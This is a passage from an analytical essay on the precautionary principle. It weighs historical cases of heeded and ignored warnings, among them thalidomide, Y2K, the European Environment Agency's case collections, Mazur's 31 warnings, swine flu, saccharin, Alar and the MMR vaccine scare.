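The hole gave the public a visible signal, which helps explain why governments tightened the treaty so quickly after 1987, but it cannot explain the earlier aerosol ban. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Cass Sunstein (2007) stresses national self-interest instead. The Reagan administration estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, largely by preventing deaths from skin cancer. On those figures, the country would have gained even by acting alone.

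The treaty was also easy to revise. Members can tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote, without each government having to ratify the change. This mattered because the cuts agreed in 1987 would have let chlorine in the stratosphere keep rising. Easy revision also made an early agreement less risky, since governments could correct a limit that proved too strict or too weak. All these conditions were present at once, so we cannot tell from the ozone case which of them another treaty could do without.

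### Thalidomide in the United States

In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the agency a month earlier. The company had to show that the drug was safe, but it could start selling if the FDA did not object within 60 days. Kelsey found the safety data inadequate and repeatedly asked for more, and each request restarted the 60-day period.

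In February 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage after taking thalidomide for months. By May she was also asking the company for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. In November the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked thalidomide to missing and shortened limbs in newborns, and its German manufacturer withdrew it within days. Around 10,000 affected babies were born worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, where Richardson-Merrell had distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to doctors for trials.

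When Kelsey first held up thalidomide, she had incomplete data and no warning about birth defects. She then received a report of a different harm, so it was partly luck that the drug she delayed was so dangerous. Her decision was still good on the evidence she had. Patients lost little by waiting because other sedatives were available, and the law placed the burden of proof on the company. Otherwise, someone would have had to show that thalidomide was dangerous while Americans were already taking it.

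### The year-2000 date fault and the prevention paradox

Early programmers saved expensive computer memory by storing years as two digits. In 2000, a program written this way could read "00" as 1900 and calculate the age of someone born in 1965 as minus 65. The computer scientist Bob Bemer warned about the fault in 1971, but most organisations took it seriously only after Peter de Jager's article "Doomsday 2000" appeared in 1993. Programmers then searched old code and either expanded the years to four digits or made the software treat low numbers as years in the 2000s. Estimates of the worldwide cost ran from $300 billion to $600 billion, including new computers that some firms would have bought anyway.

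Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Some people concluded that the software repairs had worked, others that the danger had been a myth. The outcome could not settle the argument, because January would have been quiet whether programmers had successfully repaired a serious fault or the fault had been trivial. This is the prevention paradox, in which a warning heeded in time leaves no harm to show it was right. (Epidemiologists use the same term for a measure that helps a population a great deal but offers little to each person.)

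Successful precautions can look unnecessary because the harm they prevent never appears. Thalidomide was an exception because West Germany sold the drug, and the birth defects there showed what Americans had avoided. CFCs were another, since ozone loss became visible before the controls took effect. For the Y2K bug, the closest equivalent is a comparison with countries and organisations that did little to prepare.

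*The Y2K Scare*, by the economist John Quiggin (2005), compares places that prepared heavily with those that prepared little, and argues that much of the spending on the Y2K bug was unnecessary. Italy, Russia and South Korea had prepared much less than the United States, Britain or Australia, but their problems were no more serious. Only 28 per cent of American schools had finished work on their critical systems by September 1999, and an estimated 1.5 million small American businesses had done nothing. On the first working day of 2000, the US Small Business Administration received only about 40 calls about computer problems.

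These comparisons are good evidence against the predictions of general collapse, but weaker evidence about banks, power companies and government payrolls. The organisations that spent most were often those with the most old software and the most to lose, while a small shop with a new personal computer had much less to repair. Late starters also benefited from other people's spending, since software companies sold or gave the same corrected programs to customers everywhere.

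Tests before 2000 avoid the paradox, because programmers could set a computer's clock forward and see what failed. These tests found many real faults. In Sheffield, an unrepaired fault made a hospital computer miscalculate mothers' ages and give more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Repairing systems like that one in advance was clearly worthwhile. For a school timetable or a small firm's invoices, it would usually have been cheaper to fix faults after they appeared. Nobody knows how much of the total spending went on each kind of system, so any estimate of the share wasted is a guess.

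## The European Environment Agency's case collections

The European Environment Agency, which supplies the European Union and its member governments with environmental information, published two volumes of case histories in 2001 and 2013, both titled *Late lessons from early warnings*. Together they contain 34 case studies, most of them about hazards that governments dealt with late or not at all. The first volume omits thalidomide and mentions the Y2K bug only as a possible example of needless precaution.

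### How the Agency made the two volumes

David Gee, who worked at the Agency, started the project. He and six other editors assembled 14 cases for the 2001 volume, looking for well-known hazards that scientists understood well enough to make it possible to judge how governments had responded. Besides asbestos, benzene, PCBs, CFCs and DES, the volume covers overfishing, radiation, sulphur dioxide, pollution of the Great Lakes, antibiotics and hormones in livestock, a petrol additive, a ship paint and mad cow disease.

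Each author had to answer four questions:

1. When was the first credible scientific warning?
2. What did regulators and others do or fail to do about it, and when?
3. What were the costs and benefits, and who bore them?
4. What lessons might help people make better decisions in future?

The editors acknowledged that the third question was the hardest, partly because most of the authors were technical experts, not economists. The volume therefore covers dates much better than it covers whether earlier action would have been worth its cost.

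The authors worked without pay, and many had taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, who wrote about CFCs, had helped discover the ozone hole. Morris Greenberg, a co-author of the asbestos chapter, had helped set up the first register of mesothelioma cases, and Michael Gilbertson had spent most of his career studying the Great Lakes and campaigning to clean them up. The editors disclosed these roles and said they had wanted people who knew the cases well. Four of the seven editors also wrote or co-wrote chapters. About 30 peer reviewers read the volume, but reviewers can only correct mistakes in the chapters they are given, not judge whether the 14 cases together give a fair picture of regulation.

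For the 2013 volume, the European Environment Agency took advice on topics from an advisory board, its own scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of occupational and environmental health specialists. The Collegium's mission is to bring health findings to the people who must act on them, so its members were well placed to suggest cases of neglected hazards and less likely to suggest cases of needless restrictions. The Agency again recruited people who had been substantially involved in their subjects. Authors now had to answer seven questions, and peer reviewers followed written guidelines.

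### The twelve lessons of 2001

The editors drew twelve lessons from the first 14 cases. Three of them are about looking for harm instead of waiting for it to appear. Regulators should accept that a product may be dangerous in ways nobody has thought of, pay for long-term monitoring, and search for blind spots in the existing science. The ozone hole was one such blind spot. According to the European Environment Agency, a satellite programme designed to monitor ozone had recorded major losses before Farman's team reported the hole, but the analysts thought the readings were suspect and set them aside. Farman's team found the hole while taking measurements for another purpose. The editors admit that research can also increase uncertainty. When scientists studied why bird populations around the Great Lakes had crashed, they kept finding more possible causes.

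Two institutional lessons are that regulators should be independent of the industries they regulate and that governments should remove internal obstacles to acting on a warning. Britain's response to bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is the volume's clearest example. The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food was responsible for both food safety and support for farmers, and it waited about 17 months to tell the Department of Health about the new disease. In 1988 a committee of experts thought there might be a scientific case for banning all cattle brains from human food, but that a ban was politically unfeasible. In 1996 scientists identified a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a human brain disease, and concluded that people had probably caught it from contaminated food.

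The official inquiry into BSE concluded that the ministry had not favoured farmers over consumers, but Patrick van Zwanenberg and Erik Millstone, who wrote the chapter, found that hard to reconcile with the evidence. The inquiry did criticise the government for putting too much effort into reassuring the public. American officials had been more cautious, and in the mid-1970s they used the same evidence about scrapie, a similar disease in sheep, to keep infected meat out of food and animal feed.

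Two more lessons are that regulators should question a product's claimed benefits and compare it with other ways of meeting the same need. Paint makers added the compound tributyltin to ship paint to stop marine life from growing on hulls. Around 1970 researchers found female sea snails with male sex organs, and between 1976 and 1981 oyster larvae repeatedly failed to settle in Arcachon Bay in France, which nearly destroyed the fishery. France banned the paint on small vessels in 1982. Large ships continued to use it, and in 1999 governments agreed on a 2008 deadline for removing it from all hulls.

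Tributyltin was difficult to replace. Copper paints generally needed an additional biocide, and one of these, Irgarol 1051, harmed marine plants. Some defenders of tributyltin treated this as a reason to keep it. The chapter favored non-stick coatings, which release no poison, although shipowners did not yet know how well these would work on large vessels. If regulators had required a different chemical, they might have replaced one pollutant with another.

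Four lessons are about drawing on a wider range of knowledge. Regulators should consult more scientific disciplines, check how people use a product in practice, listen to workers and local residents, and consider the values of different social groups. When oil companies adopted MTBE, a petrol additive that replaced lead, the assessors relied on experts in engines, combustion and air pollution. They largely ignored available information that MTBE persists in groundwater and makes it taste and smell unpleasant. American regulators also underestimated how much petrol leaked from storage tanks.

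Workers can be wrong too. When Gee visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s, workers cited the healthy pensioners at the annual party as proof that the job was safe, overlooking those who had died of asbestos disease. The editors therefore wanted regulators to examine local knowledge as critically as expert opinion.

The final lesson is to act when there are "reasonable grounds for concern". In 1969 Britain's Swann Committee argued that the evidence on antibiotics in animal feed already justified restrictions and that calls for more research should not delay them. Its recommendations were influential at first, but officials later diluted them. Even the European Union's 1999 ban covered only some of the antibiotics used as growth promoters. This lesson is in tension with most of the others, which are about learning more before deciding. The editors recognised the danger of "paralysis by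 analysis" but gave no rule for when to stop gathering information.

### Costs, justice and innovation

The second volume has more on why companies resist warnings and who pays for the damage. Marc Le Menestrel and Julian Rode reviewed both volumes and found that in virtually every case, companies thought it was profitable to keep using the hazardous product. In his chapter for the agency, David Gee explains that companies could profit because other people bore most of the cost of the harm. To make denial less profitable, he recommends taxes, charges and assurance bonds, which require a company to put up money in advance against possible damage. But someone would have to set the size of the bond before anyone knew how dangerous the product was, and the same uncertainty makes regulation difficult.

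The mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan is the volume's most detailed example of injustice to victims. The chemical company Chisso released methylmercury into the bay, and people who ate the fish suffered severe and sometimes fatal brain damage. In 1956 officials identified the disease and attributed it to factory waste, but the government did not stop the pollution or ban eating the fish. Chisso stopped using the process responsible in 1968. According to the European Environment Agency, the company first paid victims small sums of "sympathy money". The government adopted more generous criteria for compensation in 1971, then narrowed them in 1977 after claims and costs soared. Japan's Supreme Court rejected the narrower criteria in 2004.

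The volume proposes insurance schemes that would compensate future victims without such a long fight. In a comment on the beryllium industry in the same volume, Tee Guidotti argues that companies commit themselves to defending a product partly because they fear the cost of admitting the danger. He suggests forgiving some past liabilities and reducing punitive damages so that companies can change course. This might bring warnings to light sooner, but companies would pay less for harm they had already caused and might expect the same leniency next time.

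The European Environment Agency argues that precaution can encourage innovation, even when the feared risk proves smaller than expected or nonexistent. DuPont's search for CFC substitutes fits this argument, since the company resumed it when regulation looked likely. But substitutes developed because of a restriction are much easier to find than products abandoned because of one, so such examples can't show whether precaution increases innovation overall.

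Gee makes a stronger point about research budgets. Over two decades, the European Union spent €28.5 billion on nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology research, but only about 3 per cent went to studying possible hazards. The US Department of Agriculture spent about 1 per cent of its biotechnology research budget on risks between 1992 and 2002. Nobody has established the right share, but governments are unlikely to get early warnings if they spend so little on looking for them.

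### What happened to the issues that were open in 2013

The 2013 volume also covered several products whose dangers were still in dispute. These chapters are a fairer test of the Agency's judgement than the historical ones, because the authors could not know how the disputes would end.

| Issue in 2013 | Later evidence and decisions | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Neonicotinoid insecticides and bees | The European Food Safety Authority found in 2018 that most uses posed a risk to bees, and the European Union banned outdoor use of three of them | Towards harm |
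| Bisphenol A, used in some plastics and can linings | The same authority cut its tolerable daily intake 20,000-fold in 2023, and the European Union decided in 2024 to ban it in food packaging | Towards harm, with the safe dose in dispute |
| Mobile phones and brain tumours | A review for the World Health Organization in 2024 found that phone use probably does not increase the risk of brain cancer | Towards safety |
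| Nanomaterials | The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type of carbon nanotube as possibly carcinogenic in 2014, but found too little evidence to classify others | Unresolved as a group |

The evidence that neonicotinoid insecticides harm exposed bees is stronger than the evidence that they explain the decline of pollinators. France restricted one of them, sold as Gaucho, in 1999, and Gee counts that ban as a successful use of precaution.

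The case of bisphenol A is less clear. The Agency's introduction listed the chemical among the false negatives in 2013, before scientists had settled the question, although the chapter's own title called the science "contested". Later decisions have supported the concern, but Germany's risk assessment institute disputed the new European intake limit and proposed one a thousand times higher.

The chapter on mobile phones is the clearest setback for the Agency's method. Gee wrote it with Lennart Hardell and Michael Carlberg, whose own studies were among the main evidence for a link with brain tumours. In a review for the World Health Organization, Ken Karipidis and colleagues combined evidence from many more researchers and did not find a link. The Agency's practice of recruiting participants as authors works better for historical cases, where readers can compare an author's account with the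 outcome, than for open disputes in which the author is defending his own results.

Nanomaterials are too varied to judge as a group, because particles of different substances share little except their size. Of the three narrower warnings, two look at least partly right and one looks wrong. This is a reasonable record for warnings issued under uncertainty, but three cases are far too few to establish a success rate.

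### Warning lags in ten cases

In 2001 the European Environment Agency concluded that the gap between warning and effective action was often decades, and in some cases more than a century. The table below gives the gap for ten cases, calculated from the dates in the two volumes. The last column gives the gap from a later, stronger warning where there was one, as in the earlier comparison for asbestos and benzene.

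| Hazard | First warning | First effective restriction | Lag in years | Lag from a stronger warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1898, British factory inspector's report | 1999, British ban | 101 | 69 (1930, survey of workers) |
| Benzene | 1897, Swedish report of blood disease | 1987, US workplace limit | 90 | 61 (1926, survey of US plants) |
| Leaded petrol | 1922, letter to the US Public Health Service | 1972, German limit | 50 | 7 (1965, Patterson's paper) |
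| PCBs | 1937, liver damage in workers and rats | 1972, Swedish ban on open uses | 35 | 3 (1969, residues in Baltic wildlife) |
| Antibiotics in animal feed | 1965, evidence of resistance | 1999, European ban on some antibiotics as growth promoters | 34 | 30 (1969, Swann Committee) |
| DES in pregnancy | 1938, cancer in animals | 1971, US warning against use | 33 | 18 (1953, trial finding no benefit) |
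| Tributyltin paint | 1970, changes in sea snails | 1982, French ban on small vessels | 12 | 6 (1976, oyster larvae fail) |
| Mercury at Minamata | 1956, disease identified | 1968, factory abandons the process | 12 | 12 (same warning) |
| BSE | 1979, warning about germs in animal feed | 1989, British feed ban | 10 | 3 (1986, first cases in cattle) |
| CFCs | 1974, Molina and Rowland's paper | 1977, US aerosol ban | 3 | 3 (same warning) |

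The lags from the first warning range from 3 to 101 years, with a median of 33.5. The lags from the stronger warnings range from 3 to 69 years, with a median of 9.5. These figures are calculated from the dates in the table and are not findings of the Agency.

Several of the dates are open to argument. The Agency's chronology for PCBs begins with skin disease in 1899, 30 years before mass production started, and counting from then would more than double the lag. Gee dates the French ban on tributyltin to 1984, two years later than the first volume does. The American aerosol ban comes a year later if it is dated to the final rule of 1978. The restriction on BSE may not have been very effective, since inspectors in 1995 found that almost half the slaughterhouses they checked were breaking the rules on removing risky offal.

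The choice of end date matters less than the choice of start date. The median time from the first warning rises only from 33.5 to 36 years if the count instead ends with the removal of tributyltin from all ships in 2008, the end of American PCB production in 1979, the end of American leaded petrol in 1995, the stricter BSE measures of 1996 and the end of CFC production in richer countries that same year. Most of the disagreement about how slow governments were is therefore about how much evidence should have been enough to make them act.

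The five warnings issued since 1956 have a median lag of 12 years, compared with 50 for the five earlier ones. This difference exaggerates any improvement, because a book published in 2001 could include a century of delay after a warning from 1898 but at most 31 years after one from 1970. Governments may still have become quicker as environmental agencies and laws became more common.

Regulators sometimes acted quickly once the evidence was striking. Gee points out that four to seven cases of very rare cancers or reduced sperm counts were enough to prompt action on DES, vinyl chloride (a chemical used to make plastic) and the pesticide DBCP. An unusual harm is much easier to trace than a small increase in a common disease.

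### Choosing cases by their outcome

The main criticism of the two collections is that the editors chose cases because they had ended badly. In 2001 they described all 14 cases as false negatives. Gee later counted five of the 34 cases as precautionary actions: the French bans on tributyltin and Gaucho, and European measures on hormones in cattle, genetically modified organisms and antibiotics in animal feed. Even this count is generous. According to the tributyltin chapter, it would be difficult to call any of the action on tributyltin paint precautionary, since governments had acted only after extensive damage.

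The editors had anticipated the criticism and replied that they had asked industry for examples of needless precaution but found none suitable. They mentioned two other possible candidates, the ban on dumping sewage sludge in the North Sea and the work on the Y2K bug, but investigated neither. Their request to industry does show that they were willing to print cases against their own argument.

Their reply still doesn't answer the criticism. A few industry representatives failing to produce good examples is weak evidence that such examples are rare. The editors could draw on decades of medical and environmental research into asbestos or PCBs, but researchers have much less reason to keep studying a product after a government has banned it, so proof that a ban was unnecessary may never appear. Even if industry had supplied six excellent cases, the volume would have contained six false positives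 alongside its 14 false negatives only because the editors had asked for six.

This matters less for the Agency's 2001 aim of learning from past mistakes, since studying ministries that ignored warnings is a sensible way to understand how that happens. But the lessons may not help distinguish bad decisions from good ones. Regulators who correctly dismissed a false alarm may also have lacked long-term monitoring or relied on industry data, and the collections contain almost no such cases.

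By 2013 the European Environment Agency acknowledged the absence of false positives as a gap and included a chapter on 88 alleged examples to fill it. The introduction went further than the first volume, claiming that false positives were "few and far between" compared with false negatives. The case histories can't support that claim, because the editors could easily have found 34 of them however many harmless products governments had wrongly restricted.

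## Catalogues and histories of false alarms

Critics of precaution have also compiled collections of warnings. Most have the opposite bias to the European Environment Agency's volumes, because the compilers chose warnings they believed to be false. Allan Mazur, a sociologist at Syracuse University, largely avoided this problem by taking his warnings from a list that someone else had compiled for another purpose.

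### Wildavsky, and Lieberman and Kwon

In *But is it true?* (1995), Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, examined alarms over pesticides, dioxin, acid rain and Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built around a chemical waste dump. He wanted to show that ordinary citizens could judge scientific disputes. He recruited undergraduates and graduate students to help, none of them scientists, according to *Balance in the Earth*, a review of the book in The New Republic. In his conclusion, he rejected the precautionary principle.

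Wildavsky preferred what he called resilience. *Risk and Safety*, an essay he wrote with Adam Wildavsky, sets out the case for it. To prevent a harm, a government has to know what the harm will be, how likely it is and which remedy will work, and it seldom knows all three. A resilient society instead builds up wealth and knowledge, then uses them to recover from harms as they appear. This is sensible advice for harms that show themselves quickly and can be repaired, but poor advice for slow or irreversible harms such as those from asbestos and PCBs.

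*Facts Versus Fears*, by Lieberman and Kwon, came from the American Council on Science and Health, which got part of its funding from industry. It covers scares about coffee, mobile phones, electric blankets and benzene in Perrier water, among others. Lieberman and Kwon call the scares "unfounded" in the subtitle, before presenting any evidence. Hansen and Tickner complain that compilers of such lists use different criteria for a false alarm and often don't state them.

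PCBs and asbestos appear both among Wildavsky's scares and among the Agency's neglected warnings. The two verdicts can be compatible, since someone may accept that asbestos killed factory workers and still doubt that a school should remove undamaged asbestos from its ceilings. But a tally that counts "asbestos" as one false alarm or one true one will hide the difference between these two claims.

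### Mazur's 31 warnings

Edward Lawless and his team published *Technology and Social Shock* in 1977. They identified more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news reports about a technology alarmed part of the public, and they studied 45 in detail. They meant the 45 to be representative but followed no strict criteria in choosing them. For many of these alarms, nobody yet knew the outcome.

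Mazur (2010), in *True Warnings and False Alarms* (first published in 2004), re-examined Lawless's cases with 30 to 50 years of hindsight. He dropped those without a serious threat to human health, including a crop disease and a quarrel over an antique statue, and kept 31. These include thalidomide, DDT, asbestos, fluoridated water, nerve gas disposal and injuries on synthetic turf.

Mazur then judged whether each warning had proved true. He relied on the scientific literature, interviews and the positions of bodies such as the US National Academy of Sciences, and he did not treat a case as undecided just because some experts dissented. Where there was no compelling evidence either way, he sometimes went by what regulators did. For example, nobody knew whether very low doses of X-rays were harmful, but regulators agreed that people should avoid unnecessary exposure, so he counted the early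 warnings as valid. This is hard to defend in a study of whether caution was warranted, because a regulator's caution is not evidence of harm.

He found 18 valid warnings and 13 false ones, so 58 per cent were true, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in Resources from the institute that published the book. The margin of error would run from about 41 to 74 per cent if the 31 cases were a random sample, but they were not quite random. In this set, dismissing every alarm in the newspapers would have been wrong more often than right, though believing them all would still have been wrong about two times in five.

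The figure covers false alarms, not regulatory false positives, so it doesn't measure how often regulators overreact. Lawless also left out routine occupational hazards and included only cases that had reached the popular press, which would have excluded Lucy Deane's report on asbestos.

Mazur mainly wanted to find features, visible at the start, that separate true warnings from false ones. The best indicator was the source of the first news report. Warnings from scientists doing ordinary research at recognised institutions were true more than twice as often as warnings from government officials or citizen advocates. Scientists who knew that high doses of radiation cause cancer warned about the shoe-fitting fluoroscope, an X-ray machine used in shops. The early warnings about fluoridation came from political activists in Wisconsin who objected to "rat poison" in the water.

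Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared when no other health threats were already in the news. Mazur had expected heavily promoted stories to be false more often, but Resources reports that hype made no difference.

The finding about sources is partly circular. Mazur let established scientific bodies decide which warnings were true, and then found that warnings from established scientific institutions were true more often. He may well be right anyway, since those institutions have better ways of detecting a hazard, but a correct warning that the establishment never accepted would count against outsiders in his table. His hallmarks also only change how likely a warning is to be true. Rachel Carson, whose *Silent Spring* warned about DDT, failed both tests because she wrote as a journalist and a citizen, shortly after well-publicised alarms over cranberries and thalidomide.

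Mazur separates the question of whether a warning proved true from the question of whether heeding it was wise at the time. The second question matters more for judging regulators, and answering it requires detailed histories. Hansen and Tickner accept only four cases as genuine regulatory false positives, all of them American: the 1976 swine flu programme, saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight.

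### The swine flu programme of 1976

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a respiratory infection, and one died after a forced march. They had a new strain of influenza that resembled the virus of 1918–1919, which had killed 40 to 50 million people.

Officials had other reasons to worry. New strains typically appeared at low levels late in one flu season and caused an epidemic in the next. Under one theory, major epidemics came every eleven years, and the last three had been in 1946, 1957 and 1968. Under another, virulent strains returned after 60 or 70 years, which also fitted the timing. As far as anyone knew, every new strain had caused a major epidemic.

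In March the advisory committee on immunisation at the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, met to discuss the next season's vaccines. One member suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. He thought doctors should be careful about putting foreign material into people, especially 200 million of them. The minutes record no real discussion of this. By some accounts David Sencer, the CDC's director, talked it over with a few members during a break and rejected it because distribution would take too long.

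Sencer had evidence for this from 1957, when doctors had given only about a quarter of the available doses before the outbreaks became massive. He recommended that the federal government buy 200 million doses and leave the states to plan the vaccinations, at a cost of about $135 million. President Ford consulted leading experts on 24 March, and they unanimously supported the plan, though many felt that Ford had already made up his mind. Ford later said, "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution."

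The vaccination programme looks like a reasonable gamble on the figures available. The 1957 pandemic had killed about 70,000 Americans and cost the country $7 billion, and the 1968 pandemic had killed about 33,000 and cost $3.9 billion. If the vaccine prevented all of that damage, a $135 million programme was worth its price when the chance of a pandemic was above 2 per cent for one like 1957, or 3.5 per cent for one like 1968. If it prevented only half, the thresholds rise to 4 and 7 per cent. Few experts in March 1976 would have put the chance so low.

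But the calculation leaves out side effects, and it supports buying the vaccine more strongly than it supports giving it to people. Evidence that the virus was mild emerged during preparations for the programme. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed minor symptoms, and concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely. An American study in monkeys also suggested that the disease was mild. By the time vaccinations began that autumn, no wider outbreak had followed the one at Fort Dix.

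The feared pandemic never came, but about 40 million people had been vaccinated when the CDC suspended the programme in December. Doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that can cause paralysis, six of them fatal. The rate was about one in 100,000 to 200,000 among vaccinated people, compared with less than one in a million among everyone else.

Federal agencies spent over $100 million on the programme, and state and local agencies spent about $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the government paid $83 million in compensation. Including legal and administrative costs, the lawsuits probably cost as much as the federal programme. The programme had some lasting benefits, including a national disease surveillance system and a better understanding of Guillain-Barré syndrome.

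Hansen and Tickner write that even in hindsight the decision was not obviously wrong. That is a fair judgment of the decision to make the vaccine, but the failure to openly debate storing it is harder to excuse. Precaution was also a reason to store it, because mass vaccination exposes many people to any harm the vaccine might cause. Officials gave much more weight to a possible epidemic than to that possible harm.

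### Saccharin and the rat's bladder

Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, caused bladder cancer in laboratory rats. In the Canadian study that prompted regulators to act in 1977, it made up as much as 5 per cent of the animals' diet, a dose that a person could match only by drinking hundreds of diet sodas a day. The cancers appeared mainly in male rats, especially those exposed since before birth.

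American law at the time forbade any food additive that caused cancer in animals, whatever the dose, so the FDA proposed a ban on saccharin. It was then the only artificial sweetener widely available in the United States, and dieters and diabetics protested. Congress blocked the ban later that year and instead required a label warning that saccharin caused cancer in laboratory animals.

Researchers eventually worked out why the rats were different. At very high doses, sodium saccharin changes the chemistry of rat urine, which is high in protein and calcium phosphate, so that tiny crystals form. The crystals damage the bladder lining, the cells multiply to repair it, and over a lifetime of repair some become cancerous. Human urine has a different composition and does not form these crystals. Congress removed the labelling requirement in 2000. Most scientists now accept that saccharin does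 not cause bladder cancer in people, although Hansen and Tickner note that a few still dispute the mechanism.

Saccharin illustrates a general complaint about animal tests. Wildavsky and Wildavsky argue that scientists can learn little about small doses in people from massive doses in rodents unless they know how a chemical causes cancer. They list a risk of about one death per 100,000 people a year from one saccharin-sweetened drink a day, assuming that risk falls in proportion to dose. If there is a safe threshold, the risk is probably zero. But regulators usually have to decide before anyone knows the mechanism, and the early rodent tests on DES pointed to a real danger.

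The label was a reasonable decision in 1977. It cost little, left saccharin on sale and gave consumers accurate information about the cancer findings in rats. A ban would have been much harder to justify, since people who wanted a sweet drink without sugar had few alternatives. Critics who cite saccharin against precaution have a stronger case against the rule that would have made the ban automatic than against the label Congress chose.

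### Food irradiation and the approvals that did not come

Irradiating food with gamma rays, X-rays or electron beams kills insects and bacteria and slows ripening. The energies used do not make the food radioactive. The FDA allowed it for wheat, potatoes and canned bacon in 1963, after years of government-funded research.

In 1968 the FDA withdrew its permission to irradiate bacon after a review found harm in animals fed irradiated food, including fewer surviving offspring. It approved no further uses of food irradiation until 1983.

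The safety of irradiated food was unusually difficult to test. Radiation creates new compounds in food, and toxicologists would normally feed each one to animals separately at high doses, but there were too many to isolate. Researchers tried to create a safety margin by irradiating the food much more heavily, but the animals refused to eat it. When the FDA reviewed more than 400 toxicology studies published up to 1982, it judged that only five met 1980 standards and could support safety on their own.

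The World Health Organization concluded in 1981 that food irradiated at doses up to 10 kilograys, a measure of absorbed radiation, was safe to eat. The WHO and a British committee found that nearly all the compounds formed by irradiation also occur in ordinary or cooked food. The FDA allowed irradiation of spices in 1983 and later of fruit, pork, poultry, red meat and eggs, requiring labels on whole foods. Opponents still worried about a group of compounds that form only when fat is irradiated, but the first studies suggesting that one of them damaged DNA had not verified that compound's identity or purity.

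Withdrawing permission in 1968 was reasonable on the evidence, but the fifteen-year wait that followed is more open to criticism. Only five of more than 400 studies were sound, so the FDA could hardly have been confident much earlier, though better-designed research in the 1970s might have shortened the wait. Hansen and Tickner maintain that more research could not have prevented any of the four errors they describe, but even if they are right, research can still determine how long an error lasts.

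The cost of the delay is uncertain. One estimate put American losses from food-borne disease at up to $5.3 billion a year, and the US Department of Agriculture estimated that irradiating just 10 per cent of poultry could save up to $50 million a year. But shoppers remained reluctant to buy irradiated food even after the FDA approved it, so earlier approval would probably have brought only part of these savings. Better hygiene on farms and in factories could also prevent some of the disease. The finding of safety applies only to consumers, because Hansen and Tickner did not find similar evidence about the workers who operate the equipment.

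### Planting for a second corn blight

Southern corn leaf blight is a fungal disease that destroyed a large part of the American maize crop in 1970. It spread so far because most farmers had planted hybrids with the same genetic weakness. The US Department of Agriculture expected the blight to return in 1971 and decided that the country should plant more maize to make up for the losses.

The blight returned but did much less damage, probably because the weather was different, so the extra planting was unnecessary. Little has been written about the episode, and Hansen and Tickner could not analyse its costs and benefits in depth.

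This is the least convincing of the four false positives. The Department was right about the hazard and wrong only about its severity, which depended on weather that nobody could forecast a season ahead. Planting a reserve after a disastrous harvest is a form of insurance, and insurance is not a mistake merely because it turns out not to be needed. The case also involved no ban or restriction on a product, so it offers little guidance to a regulator considering one.

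### Alar and the size of a risk

*Health Scares*, a review of research on the subject, points out that scares can grow out of legitimate concerns. A gap between the perceived risk and the actual one distinguishes scares from other concerns. Alar, a chemical that American growers had used on apples since the 1960s, fits that description, though people still disagree about how large the gap was.

High doses of Alar or one of its breakdown products caused tumours in laboratory animals. For people who ate normal amounts of apple products, the EPA estimated the added lifetime risk of fatal cancer at between one in 100,000 and one in 10 million. For people who ate large amounts, as young children often do, the figure was about three in 10,000. In 1989 an environmental group's report on the danger to children reached a national television audience. Apple sales fell sharply, and the manufacturer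 withdrew Alar from food crops.

Critics of the scare cited the risk to the typical consumer, while its supporters cited the risk to children. Wildavsky and Wildavsky describe a common EPA safety threshold of one extra death per million people exposed over a lifetime. The risk to the average apple eater was near that level, but the estimate for heavy consumers was 300 times higher. Both estimates came from animal studies and assumed that risk stays proportional to dose even when doses are small.

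Saccharin and Alar were similar in estimated potency and public exposure, yet consumers wanted saccharin kept on the market and Alar taken off it. The difference was partly emotional, but it also had a reasonable basis. Dieters chose saccharin and benefited from it themselves, whereas parents buying apple juice gained little from Alar and usually didn't know it was there.

Ending the use of Alar was reasonable at the time, because growers could produce apples without it and its benefit was modest. The panic was unreasonable, because a child who had already drunk apple juice made from treated fruit faced a very small risk, and the evidence did not justify treating a single apple as poison. Neither side has been proved wrong, since a risk as small as the EPA estimated would not be detectable in cancer statistics.

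### The MMR vaccine

In Wakefield's small 1998 study of autism and the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, parents or doctors recalled that the first signs had appeared within two weeks of vaccination. The study had no comparison group. Children normally receive the vaccine at about the age when parents begin to notice autism, so some would show signs soon afterwards even if the vaccine had no effect.

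Several large studies found no association between the MMR vaccine and autism, and expert reviews concluded that the studies supporting one had serious flaws. Ten of the original paper's authors withdrew their support for the suggested link in 2004, and *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010.

Health agencies kept recommending the MMR vaccine throughout the scare, and the evidence available in 1998 already supported that decision. Withdrawing the vaccine would have removed a proven protection against measles because of an unproven suspicion, which would have been a mistake at almost any plausible probability that the suspicion was correct. Critics of precaution have nonetheless used the scare as an example of what the precautionary principle does.

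The harm came from parents' decisions. Vaccination rates fell in Britain, and years later measles spread among children who had missed their doses. An outbreak around Swansea in Wales in 2012 and 2013 had more than 1,000 reported cases. But the false alarm did not cause every outbreak. Hansen and Tickner report that an earlier rise in mumps in England and Wales was largely among young adults who had missed the programme when it began in 1988.

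The MMR warning should have been one of the more reliable ones by Mazur's best hallmark, because it came from researchers at a London teaching hospital and appeared in a leading medical journal. The study's design gave much better grounds for doubt than its source did.

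## The study that counted false positives among 88 alleged cases

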